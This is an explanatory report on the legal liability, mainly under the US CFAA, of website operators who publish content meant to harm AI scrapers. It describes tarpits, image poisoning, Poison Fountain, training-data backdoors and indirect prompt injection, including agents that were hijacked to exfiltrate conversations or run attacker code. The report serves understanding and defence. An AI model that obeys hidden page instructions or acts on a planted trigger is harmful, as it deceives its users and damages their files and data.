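# Legal liability for website content published to harm AI systems that scrape it

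## What do website operators publish to harm scraping AI systems, and has a court ruled on it?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, meaning those who train the models or put them into service, collect much of their data from public websites. Programs called scrapers, or crawlers, automatically visit pages and copy what they find. Some website operators (the people or organizations that control a site and decide what it serves to visitors) object, and a number of them do more than block scrapers. They publish text or images intended to waste a scraper's time, damage a model trained on the copied pages, or steer an AI system that reads them. As of early December 2026, no reported court decision had determined whether such an operator commits a crime or owes anyone compensation.

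Much of the legal analysis turns on what the content does and at what moment it does it, so the technical side comes first.

### How a page reaches a model

A web page can reach an AI model by two routes, and the slower one is through training. A scraper fetches the page, stores its text and follows its links to the next page. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, reported in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) that AI crawlers sent more than 50 billion requests to its network every day, just under 1% of all the web requests it saw. Scraping also has many uses unrelated to AI. Tori Noble, writing on the technology-policy blog Techdirt in June 2026, listed journalism, security research, price comparison and the archiving of old websites among them, but acknowledged that AI bots can slow a site down or knock it offline.

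Developers filter the text they collect before training on it, removing spam, duplicates and gibberish. In May 2024 Laxmi Korada of Microsoft reported that all the leading AI companies had developed countermeasures against poisoned data, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025). During training, a computer adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model until the model predicts the filtered text well. The trained model usually contains no stored copy of a given page. Any influence the page had is spread across those numbers and may show up months later in answers to people who never saw the page.

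The faster route does not involve training. When someone asks a question of a chatbot that has a search tool, or gives a task to an AI agent (a system that browses, writes messages or makes purchases on a user's behalf), the software may fetch a web page and add its text to the model's input. A false or hostile page can then take effect within hours of publication, and it generally stops having an effect once the operator takes it down or the search tool stops selecting it.

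Website operators conventionally use a file named robots.txt, kept at a standard address on the site, to ask automated visitors not to fetch certain pages. The file doesn't block access, so it works only if whoever runs the scraper chooses to honour it. Ars Technica reported accusations in 2024 that Anthropic's crawler was hitting some websites a million or more times a day, and that other AI companies were ignoring robots.txt as well. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that the company's systems respect the file. Whether ignoring the file has legal consequences is disputed.

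### Four kinds of content

Artists were early users of these countermeasures. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, built two programs, Glaze and Nightshade, after artists wrote to them for help in 2022. An image-generating model learns to associate words with visual features and stores those associations in a kind of internal map, with related concepts close together. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* explains that both programs change an image's pixels in ways that people barely notice but that put concepts in the wrong place on the map. Glaze hides an artist's individual style, so that a model trained on the treated pictures might mistake a bubbly cartoon style for something closer to cubism. Nightshade works more broadly by teaching the model false associations between basic things,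 so that a request for a cat produces a dog. The magazine reported that this takes a few hundred treated images. Zhao hoped that corrupted data would push companies towards paying for licences.

Glaze mainly disrupts the copying of an artist's own work, whereas Nightshade degrades the model for everyone who uses it, a difference that will matter to a lawyer. Treating one image can take hours with either tool, and neither can protect images that a developer has already collected. Other researchers have also partly broken Glaze's protection.

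A tarpit is software that wastes a scraper's time by serving it an endless supply of generated pages, each linking only to more of the same. Security engineers first used the idea against spammers. In January 2025 a developer, whom Ars Technica granted anonymity and called Aaron, released Nepenthes, a tarpit for AI crawlers. He wrote it after Facebook's crawler hit his site more than 30 million times. Nepenthes can also feed crawlers random text that resembles language, in the hope that some of it ends up in training data. Aaron described the program to users as aggressive malware and said that it trapped every major crawler except OpenAI's.

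Within days another developer, Gergely Nagy, wrote Iocaine, which focuses more on poisoning. He reported that it got rid of about 94% of his site's bot traffic almost at once. So the same software can both defend a server and attack a model, and the makers disagree about which they are building. Marcus Butler, who wrote a similar tool called Quixotic, said it offered only "a very little protection". TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes ShieldFont, a newer free typeface from a Brazilian design studio and a Danish type foundry, as a way to make scrapers take in nonsense instead of a page's real content.

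Training poisoning in the strict sense means publishing material that looks worth learning from, so that a model trained on it behaves worse or differently. It is more ambitious than publishing nonsense, which is comparatively easy to filter out. The clearest example is Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, which supplies website operators with a stream of code containing logic errors and other bugs for crawlers to collect. Futurism quoted the project's stated aim from its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An insider told the news site The Register that members of the project work for major US AI companies, and called the fountain a weapon.

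Programmers disagreed about whether it could work. In atomic128's thread *Poison Fountain* on the forum Hacker News, several participants expected developers to remove the material with statistical tests like those search engines have long used against spam, or by having a second model check it. One participant replied with a sample from the project, a tidy, well-commented program about how the Earth looks from a satellite. It gave the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about a thousand too many, and subtracted the satellite's altitude where it should have added it. A filter looking for gibberish would probably not reject it. These forum opinions and the single sample do not show that the material has made any model worse.

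The fourth kind of content, indirect prompt injection, targets AI systems that read the page live rather than models trained on it. Someone places instructions in a page so that an AI system reading it follows them. This works because the model receives the user's request and the fetched page as one continuous stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The instructions are often invisible to people, for instance white letters on a white background. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that website owners hid text in this way 25 years ago to climb the search rankings.

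In all four cases, the person who writes the tool and the operator who uses it may be different people. Nepenthes' author determines what the software can do, but the operator chooses to serve its output to visitors. The main concern here is the operator's legal position.

### A harmless decoy and a harmful joke

Two further cases, one a hidden maze and the other a false page, do not fit neatly into these groups. The first, Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, was announced in March 2025 and is still offered in the August 2026 edition of Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation. It resembles a tarpit. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site's "no crawl" directives, it leads the crawler through invisible links into a set of AI-generated pages. The crawler wastes computing power there, and because hardly any human would click four links deep, Cloudflare also learns to recognise the bot.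 Cloudflare says the content is real and related to scientific facts, though irrelevant to the site, because it did not want to add to misinformation on the internet. It shows the links only to suspected scrapers and marks the pages so that search engines leave them out. A model trained on the pages would learn little about the protected site but, if Cloudflare's description is right, nothing false.

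The hot-dog article, by contrast, was a single page with no trap in it and nothing true. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking, although Anthropic's chatbot Claude was not fooled, according to the account quoted in Schneier's blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Schneier's title is probably wrong about the mechanism, because the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up rather than been trained on it. A day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a new model on it and release the result, and one commenter on Schneier's post attributed a similar experiment to live retrieval.

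Germain meant to expose a weakness, and his hot dog example harmed nobody. But in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he described companies using the same method in earnest. In one case, glowing reviews of a medical product rested on a fake study that a company had put online. In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), Robbie Ford of Monash University similarly said that the practice might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective. This complicates any rule against "poisoned" pages, which would have to distinguish sabotage from marketing.

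The same article covers a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, which has 46,000 followers. For a time, its posts caused DuckDuckGo's AI summary to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered it clearly satire. The group's members differ from the website operators discussed here because they post on a site they don't control.

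### One example: 300 pages behind robots.txt

An invented case makes it easier to compare legal rules. The operator of an ordinary website adds a directory of 300 pages. The site's robots.txt file disallows that directory for all automated visitors, but a scraper working for an AI developer ignores the file and copies everything. Only the content of the 300 pages changes from one version of the case to the next.

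| Version | What the 300 pages contain | How harm could come about |
|---|---|---|
| A | Generated nonsense | The scraper wastes time and storage. If the developer's filters miss the pages, the model may get slightly worse. |
| B | Text written to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or pattern appears in the input | The pages must survive filtering and go into training. The model then behaves normally until someone enters the trigger. |
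| C | Hidden instructions for AI agents | An agent opens a page while working for a user and follows the instructions, for example by deleting the user's files. No training takes place. |

Version A resembles what Nepenthes serves. Version B is more precise than Poison Fountain, whose bugs are meant to make a model worse in general and do not need a trigger. Version C is likely to harm the agent's user first, and that user may never have heard of the operator and had no part in any scraping. Experiments would have to determine how much harm 300 pages could do to a large model, and the answer differs a good deal between A and B.

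### Crimes, torts and their elements

The operator could be prosecuted for a crime, sued for a tort, or both. The state prosecutes crimes and punishes them with fines or prison, and in the United States and England the prosecutor must prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person or company can sue, usually to get compensation or an order that the conduct stop. They need to show only that their version of the facts is more likely than not to be true. The main US federal statute on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), creates crimes and also lets some victims sue.

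Each crime or tort has elements, which are separate facts that the prosecutor or claimant must all prove. Negligence, for instance, requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, that he breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. A claimant who proves only three of these loses, however strong the evidence for those three. The elements of a criminal offence normally include a state of mind. One CFAA offence, for example, covers a person who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command to a computer and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. If the operator in version A served the nonsense deliberately but wanted only to keep scrapers busy and away from the rest of the site, the transmission might be easy to prove but the intended damage very hard.

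There is therefore no single answer to whether poisoning is illegal. Each version of the 300 pages has to be tested against every element of each offence and tort, and the element that is hardest to prove is not always the same.

### Lawsuits, prosecutions and bills up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, English-language news coverage of courts and legislatures included no lawsuit or prosecution against a website operator for publishing content meant to harm AI systems, and no bill aimed at such content. There may have been cases covered only in other languages, or disputes that the parties settled privately.

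The closest ruling concerns text hidden in court filings rather than on a website. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, in the Connecticut Superior Court, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, filed a new motion for default on July 24, 2026 after losing an earlier one. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd blank spaces while reading the filings on paper. They contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it. Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) includes passages from the decision showing that he kept hiding text in his filings after the court ordered him to explain himself, including on the morning of the hearing. On August 6 the judge withdrew his right to file electronically, so he must now file every document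 on paper at the clerk's office.

*The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (Harris Beach Murtha, 2026) reports that Judge Spader wrote that he could find no US decision squarely on this conduct. He compared it to a Brazilian case in which a labour court fined lawyers for the same trick. Neither case would help a claimant against a website very much. The Connecticut sanction rests on a court's inherent power over its own proceedings and on the duty of candour that everyone who files a document there accepts. A website operator owes no such duty to a scraper. The judge also did not need to find that any AI system had been misled, which a developer suing for damages would have to prove. The decision does suggest that a judge will readily see hidden instructions as an attempt to deceive, and that calling them an audit or a joke may not help much. This is relevant to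 version C but hardly at all to version A.

There are many lawsuits over scraping itself, but in these, websites and authors sue the companies that scrape them, rather than the reverse. ZwillGen's *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026) describes the main examples. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract, trespass to chattels (interference with another's movable property, here its servers) and related wrongs. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others for getting around its technical barriers. Video creators have sued Nvidia, Snap and Meta on similar grounds. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave of selling scraped news to AI developers.

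No AI developer appears to have sued a website operator over such content, and the difficulties of such a suit may explain why. The developer would have to show which site did the damage. It might also have to explain in open court why its scraper entered a directory that robots.txt disallowed, when other websites have sued over similar behaviour. If its filters caught the pages, it would have little loss to claim for.

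Members of Congress have proposed AI legislation, but on issues other than website content meant to harm scrapers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill on distillation, in which a rival copies a model by harvesting its outputs. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents involving AI agents, but the liability would fall on the agents' developers and those who run them, not on a website that misled the agent (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A House Democrat's draft would also make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

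The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also places the burden on the developer, requiring appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, which it mentions by name, as Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) notes. The same article calls the legal status of poisoning by individuals "less clear". It suggests that criminal penalties may apply under US or UK computer-misuse law, and that interfering with a model would probably breach the AI company's terms of service. A terms-of-service claim is of limited use against the operator of the 300 pages, who may never have opened an account with the developer and so never agreed to its terms.

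## How much harm can such content do to a model?

The answer depends on the type of harm. A scraper can waste bandwidth and computing on useless pages. A model can become generally worse from training on rubbish, or it can acquire a hidden backdoor. An AI system that reads a page live can give a single manipulated answer or take a single manipulated action. The law may treat these four harms differently, since they fall on different people and leave different evidence. The scraper's owner pays for wasted computing at once and can estimate the cost from server records. A loss of quality falls on the developer, who may never notice it. A backdoor may hurt nobody for years, and a manipulated action usually hurts the person whose agent took it. Whether any of these harms counts as legal "damage" is a separate question.

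### Wasted bandwidth and computing

Wasted crawling is the easiest harm to demonstrate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, sent a crawler into a local copy of the tarpit Iocaine and then into an ordinary site with the same page size and number of links per page. The crawler ran out of pages on the ordinary site after 395 requests. Iocaine produced more than four new addresses for every page fetched, and when the researchers stopped at 1,500 requests, another 5,053 addresses were waiting. A crawl like this ends only when it reaches a limit that the scraper's programmer has set. Nepenthes takes up even more of the crawler's time by sending each page slowly.

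The experiment measured losses in requests, not money. It suggests that developers can keep their losses small by capping the number of pages they scrape from any one site.

### Getting into the training data

A page cannot affect a trained model unless the developer collects and keeps it. Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that this would happen. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten image datasets that consisted of lists of web addresses rather than stored pictures. Some of the addresses belonged to expired domains, so someone who bought a domain could change the pictures after the compilers had listed them. The researchers calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two collections, each with hundreds of millions of images, for $60. They knew of no real attack of this kind, and six of the ten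 datasets now include checks against swapped content. A website operator doesn't need to buy an expired domain to swap content, because the operator already controls the address.

Filtering is a bigger obstacle. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment planted on a stranger's web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly published dataset. The overall chance was therefore about 0.13%. A website operator writes the whole page and so doesn't need a comment section, but the page must still pass the filters. The filters also rejected about 93% of the pages that carried only genuine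 comments, so they weren't detecting poison.

To test the tools' actual output, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and generated thousands of pages with Nepenthes and Iocaine. They ran all of this text through reconstructions of the filters used to build three public text datasets.

| Content | Kept by FineWeb's filters | Kept by C4's filters | Kept by DCLM's filters |
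|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages (imitating web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The figure in the last row is low partly because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English. Even so, the filters removed nearly all of the tarpit text, as the sceptics on Hacker News had predicted. Filtering worked much less well on Poison Fountain's code. Human reviewers found errors in about two thirds of the code samples they checked, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public code filter, against 95.0% of real code. However, that filter was built for code from public repositories, so the result matters only if someone uploads the poisoned code to one, rather than just serving it from a website.

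The filters responded to the form of a page, and none of them checked whether its content was true. When the researchers rebuilt the page layout of a blogger's home-made tarpit, FineWeb's filters kept 92% of the pages, but one small formatting change cut that to 16%.

Some of this material has already reached training data. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on, stored 564 different pages in the first half of 2026 from three such sites, all run by the tools' own developers. It held nothing from the one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked. They also searched more than 443 million documents in the FineWeb training dataset and found one page from Nepenthes. Commercial developers don't publish their filters, so outsiders can't tell how much gets through them.

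### A general loss of quality

Random nonsense seems to do a model very little harm. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and mixed in random tokens. When nonsense made up 5% of the data, the model's prediction error on clean text rose by only 0.2%. At 20% nonsense, it rose by about 1%, and average accuracy on four text-sorting tasks stayed at about 71%. The researchers argue that random text barely disturbs what the model learns from everything else because it has no pattern to learn. Nonsense with a more regular distribution lowered accuracy by between one and two points in one version of the sorting test and did not lower it in the other.

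These models had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and tarpit text imitates language more closely than random tokens do. Poison Fountain's plausible errors might be more harmful than either. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the output they collected, and there is currently no evidence that Poison Fountain has made any model worse, as its makers hope.

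The evidence for images once looked much stronger. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a dataset may hold hundreds of millions of pictures but few of any particular thing. The word "dog" goes with only about 0.1% of them. The researchers trained one image generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing ones with 100,000 new pictures each, adding treated images every time. With 50 treated images, well below the few hundred that Scientific American reported, a request for the targeted concept failed 70–80% of the time. After attacks on 250 separate concepts, the widely used generator Stable Diffusion XL could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything.

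However, the attack needed more treated images when there were more clean images of the same concept. In the model trained from scratch, it required treated images equal to about 2% of the clean ones related to the concept. A dataset of 600 million images might include about 600,000 with "dog" in the caption. If the same ratio held there, a poisoner would need at least 12,000 treated images of dogs. One artist's website could hardly supply that many, though thousands of artists together might.

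The experiments also assumed that developers would train on the pictures as published. In June 2025 the University of Cambridge announced LightShed, a program its researchers developed with colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio. It recognised Nightshade-treated images with 99.98% accuracy and removed the treatment. LightShed learns from public examples what the added pattern looks like, reconstructs it for each new image and subtracts it. This also works on Glaze, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), because the patterns are more regular than the pictures underneath.

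By February 2026, removing these protections no longer required a special program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) defeated six kinds of protection by asking ordinary image generators, in plain words, to clean up the picture. On one of them, Mist, which protects artists' styles much as Glaze does, the generators did better than LightShed. A developer can also keep a copy of an image and wait for better tools to remove protection that the artist had only one chance to apply. It isn't publicly known whether commercial developers clean the images they collect, but a developer claiming that Nightshade had spoiled its model would probably have to explain why it hadn't cleaned them.

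### A hidden backdoor

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that three of four kinds of attack had a measurable effect on the finished chatbot when poison made up 0.1% of the data. That was mildly reassuring, because 0.1% of a very large dataset is more than most people could plant.

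In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text but fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

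The behaviour they produced was narrow. The model wrote gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and wrote normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour partly because it is easy to measure in an unfinished model. They put the documents straight into the training data, so the documents didn't have to be scraped or pass a filter. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The figure of 250 is therefore reliable for this experimental setup, but it isn't the number of web pages needed to break a commercial chatbot.

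A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the later stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. They gave each test request to the agent 32 times and counted a success if the backdoor worked at least once. For the largest model, the success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's own request, and 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never misbehaved, and they scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer's routine checks would not reveal the backdoor.

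These results required far more poisoned text, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents at the average length used. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of requests, but that figure comes from a single training run. A backdoor that makes an agent take actions seems to need much more poisoned text than one that produces gibberish.

Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of influence. They trained models on planted comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, their largest model preferred the planted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Afterwards the gap was 2.6 points, and larger models generally kept less of the bias than small ones. The results probably differ because post-training includes plenty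 of ordinary questions and answers, which overwrite a general bias, but never includes a backdoor's trigger. If so, backdoors are more durable than general biases, as well as better hidden.

### One manipulated answer or action

The evidence on indirect prompt injection comes from real websites as well as laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. Human visitors could not see most of them. The practice is still rare, with such instructions on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the main sample. Site operators themselves had written about four in five of the instructions in that sample. The most common told the AI to return random numbers.

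The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, in four formats. Closed commercial models followed the instructions in 0.6% of trials and small open models in 4.2%, rising to 8% when the small models received the page as plain text. In six cases a model identified the trick but still followed the instruction. The models had no tools, so the worst possible outcome was a bad summary.

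Skilled attackers do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the user from finding out. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and try again, which a website operator normally can't do. The researchers describe their results as an upper bound. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the organisers had repeated the contest several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

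*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* (2026), by the browser company Brave, describes a working attack on Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets AI agents use the web. Brave asked Tabstack to summarise a page containing invisible text, which told the agent to open a form on another site, paste in the conversation so far and submit it. The agent did all of this and never produced the summary. Mozilla fixed the flaw within three weeks of Brave's report. Brave competes with Mozilla, but Mozilla confirmed the vulnerability.

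### What the 300 pages could do

The invented directory of 300 pages can now be set against these figures.

| Version | Wasted computing | General loss of quality | Backdoor | Manipulated answer or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nonsense | Yes, but very little | Too small to measure | No | Unlikely |
| B: backdoor text | Yes, but very little | Too small to measure | Possible but doubtful | Only through the backdoor |
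| C: hidden instructions | Yes, but very little | Too small to measure | No | Yes, even from one page |

Version A would probably do little harm to a model. A directory of 300 pages is finite, so it resembles the ordinary site in the Iocaine experiment more than the tarpit. Even if each page were as long as the documents in the backdoor study, the directory would contain only about 500,000 tokens. Ru and colleagues needed 800 times as much nonsense to raise the error of a very small model by 0.2%. To cause a measurable loss, an operator would need an endless supply of pages, or many other operators doing the same.

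Version B has enough pages only if at least 250 of its 300 survive filtering. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that known poisoning texts passed the filters about as often as clean texts of the same kind, so the outcome would depend mainly on how the pages were formatted. As a rough guide, if they passed at the same rates as the rebuilt tarpit pages, about 276 would get through FineWeb's filters, about 148 through C4's, and none through DCLM's. The C4 figure falls between the 100 pages that failed and the 250 that worked. The backdoor would then have to survive post-training, and the best-supported result is only that the model produces gibberish when somebody enters the trigger.

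Version C can cause harm with only one page and one visit from a susceptible agent. The loss is concrete, such as deleted files or a leaked conversation, and much easier to prove. In the Tabstack case, the agent's own log recorded that it had found a directive on the page, followed it to another site and filled in the form.

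## Does publishing it break the main US computer-misuse statute?

Publishing such content probably doesn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in most cases. Much of the Act deals with people who enter someone else's computer, which an operator who only publishes pages doesn't do. One provision doesn't require entry, and whether it applies depends largely on what the pages do. Hidden instructions that make an AI agent delete its user's files come close to an offence, but a directory of 300 pages of nonsense almost certainly doesn't.

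A prosecutor or a developer might try to use two offences in the statute's official text, published in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The access provision, § 1030(a)(2)(C), covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and so obtains information from a "protected computer". The damage provision, § 1030(a)(5)(A), covers a person who intentionally damages a protected computer, without authorization, by knowingly causing "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command". A protected computer is any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which in practice means anything connected to the internet, including a developer's servers and a laptop on which somebody runs an agent.

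A first offence under either the access or the damage provision carries up to a year in prison. The maximum for an access offence rises to five years in some circumstances, such as when the offender acted for commercial advantage. The maximum for a damage offence rises to ten years if, within a year, it caused at least $5,000 of loss or damaged ten or more protected computers, or if it caused another listed harm, such as physical injury. Attempts are also offences, so an operator whose poisoned pages were all caught by filters could still be prosecuted if there was proof that they intended to do damage.

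### Access and the "gates" test

The leading case on access is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer with permission to use a licence-plate database looked up a plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" into whether a person can enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. A bad purpose doesn't make permitted access forbidden. Orin Kerr, a Berkeley law professor whose work the Court cited, explained in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that an offender has to bypass a gate that is down. The Court did not decide whether the gate must be a technical barrier.

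The operator of the 300 pages doesn't bypass either sort of gate. The scraper comes to the operator's server and collects the pages. Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, points out in the 2026 article *Ignore Prior Instructions* that even someone who writes hidden instructions for AI agents never goes through a gate. The instructions sit in the writer's own content, which the agent had permission to read. The statute's offences of causing damage recklessly and of causing damage and loss also require unauthorized access, so they don't apply for the same reason.

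Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, takes a broader view of access. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), he discusses users who carefully word a prompt to make a chatbot produce something its developer has blocked, such as malicious code. He argues that the block is a restriction written in code, that getting round it is like passing a closed gate, and that the chatbot's answer is information obtained from a protected computer. His full law-review article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), proposes ways to reserve prosecution for the more dangerous cases.

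Kilovaty's main analogy is to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Someone types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it, revealing or deleting records. Kerr considers this illegal, and Kilovaty sees no reason to treat prompt injection differently. He acknowledges, however, that Kerr counts bypassing code as a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" rather than a "speed bump". It is hard to tell which of these a chatbot's content restrictions are. The analogy also depends on keeping commands separate from ordinary data, which programmers can do reliably with databases but not with language models.

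The analogy has a more basic weakness when applied to a website operator. The database attacker sends a command to the victim's server and obtains information, whereas the operator waits for a visit and, in versions A and B of the example, obtains nothing. A claim under the access provision would fail because it requires obtaining information, even if a judge accepted Kilovaty's whole argument about gates.

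Version C could be different if the hidden instructions made the agent send the operator a user's conversation, as Brave's attack on Tabstack could have done. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, argue that in an indirect attack like this, an innocent user unintentionally accesses the computer. They also find support for two readings in the *Van Buren* opinion. Some passages treat access as entering an area, and on that reading the attacker resembles a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages refer to obtaining information from an off-limits area, without mentioning entry. The second reading gives an operator who harvests conversations this way some reason to worry, but not one who merely publishes hostile text.

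### Who causes the transmission?

The damage provision does not require unauthorized access. When a scraper requests a page, the operator's server transmits a copy to it. It is less clear whether the operator causes that transmission, since the scraper asked for it.

Legal scholars have reached different conclusions, largely because they have had different attackers in mind. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applied the CFAA to a series of attacks on machine-learning systems and found it unclear whether the statute covered them. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) argued that poisoning a medical dataset could plausibly violate the Act, since prosecutors could describe the poisoned examples as transmitted code. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) went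 further and called poisoning a *prima facie* violation of the damage provision, meaning that its elements appear to be met unless the defendant can show otherwise.

That conclusion is less worrying for operators than it sounds, because the 2020 paper assumed a paid service whose customers send it queries, and a model that retrains on what they send. Its example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations with the public. Users taught it to repeat racist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In a case like that, the attacker clearly sends something to the system. In 2024, three of the paper's four authors also considered hostile text that an AI system collects from a website. Here, Albert and colleagues wrote that an innocent third party, not the attacker, arguably transmits the text, which they saw as a reason to limit liability. They suggested that a court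 might instead treat that party as the attacker's tool, at least where the attacker knows that a model will train on the text, but they called this a novel theory.

In doubting this, they may give too little weight to the word "causes". The damage provision doesn't require the defendant to transmit anything personally, and a 2002 appeals decision shows how much that can matter.

John Sullivan was a programmer at Lance, a company whose sales representatives used hand-held computers to communicate with headquarters. After falling out with his employer, he hid a logic bomb (code that does nothing until a set moment) in software he was preparing for those computers, then quit without telling anyone about it. About four months later, it disabled 824 of the computers. Sullivan confessed to the FBI that he had planted the code, but said at trial that it had been a harmless test. The jury convicted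 him under the damage provision.

In *United States v. Sullivan* (2002), Sullivan argued on appeal that the government had not proved that he knowingly caused the transmission of the code to the hand-held computers. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the argument as "meritless" because he had admitted inserting the code into Lance's system knowing that, if no one detected it, it would reach the hand-held computers. The court upheld his conviction and sentence.

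Much of this would help a prosecutor. Sullivan relied on his employer's system to deliver the code, as a poisoner relies on a developer's scraper and training software. His plan worked only if nobody noticed the code along the way, and someone who writes pages to slip past a filter takes the same risk. Sullivan also put the code on one set of computers and caused others to fail. A developer likewise often collects pages on one set of machines and trains its model on another.

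Still, Sullivan planted his code inside his victim's system, and the company's routine operations led to everything that followed. The operator of the 300 pages puts them on its own server, where they affect no one until a stranger chooses to fetch them. Sullivan also knew whose computers would receive the code. The decision carries limited weight anyway because it is unpublished, and under the Fourth Circuit's rules, unpublished opinions do not bind later judges.

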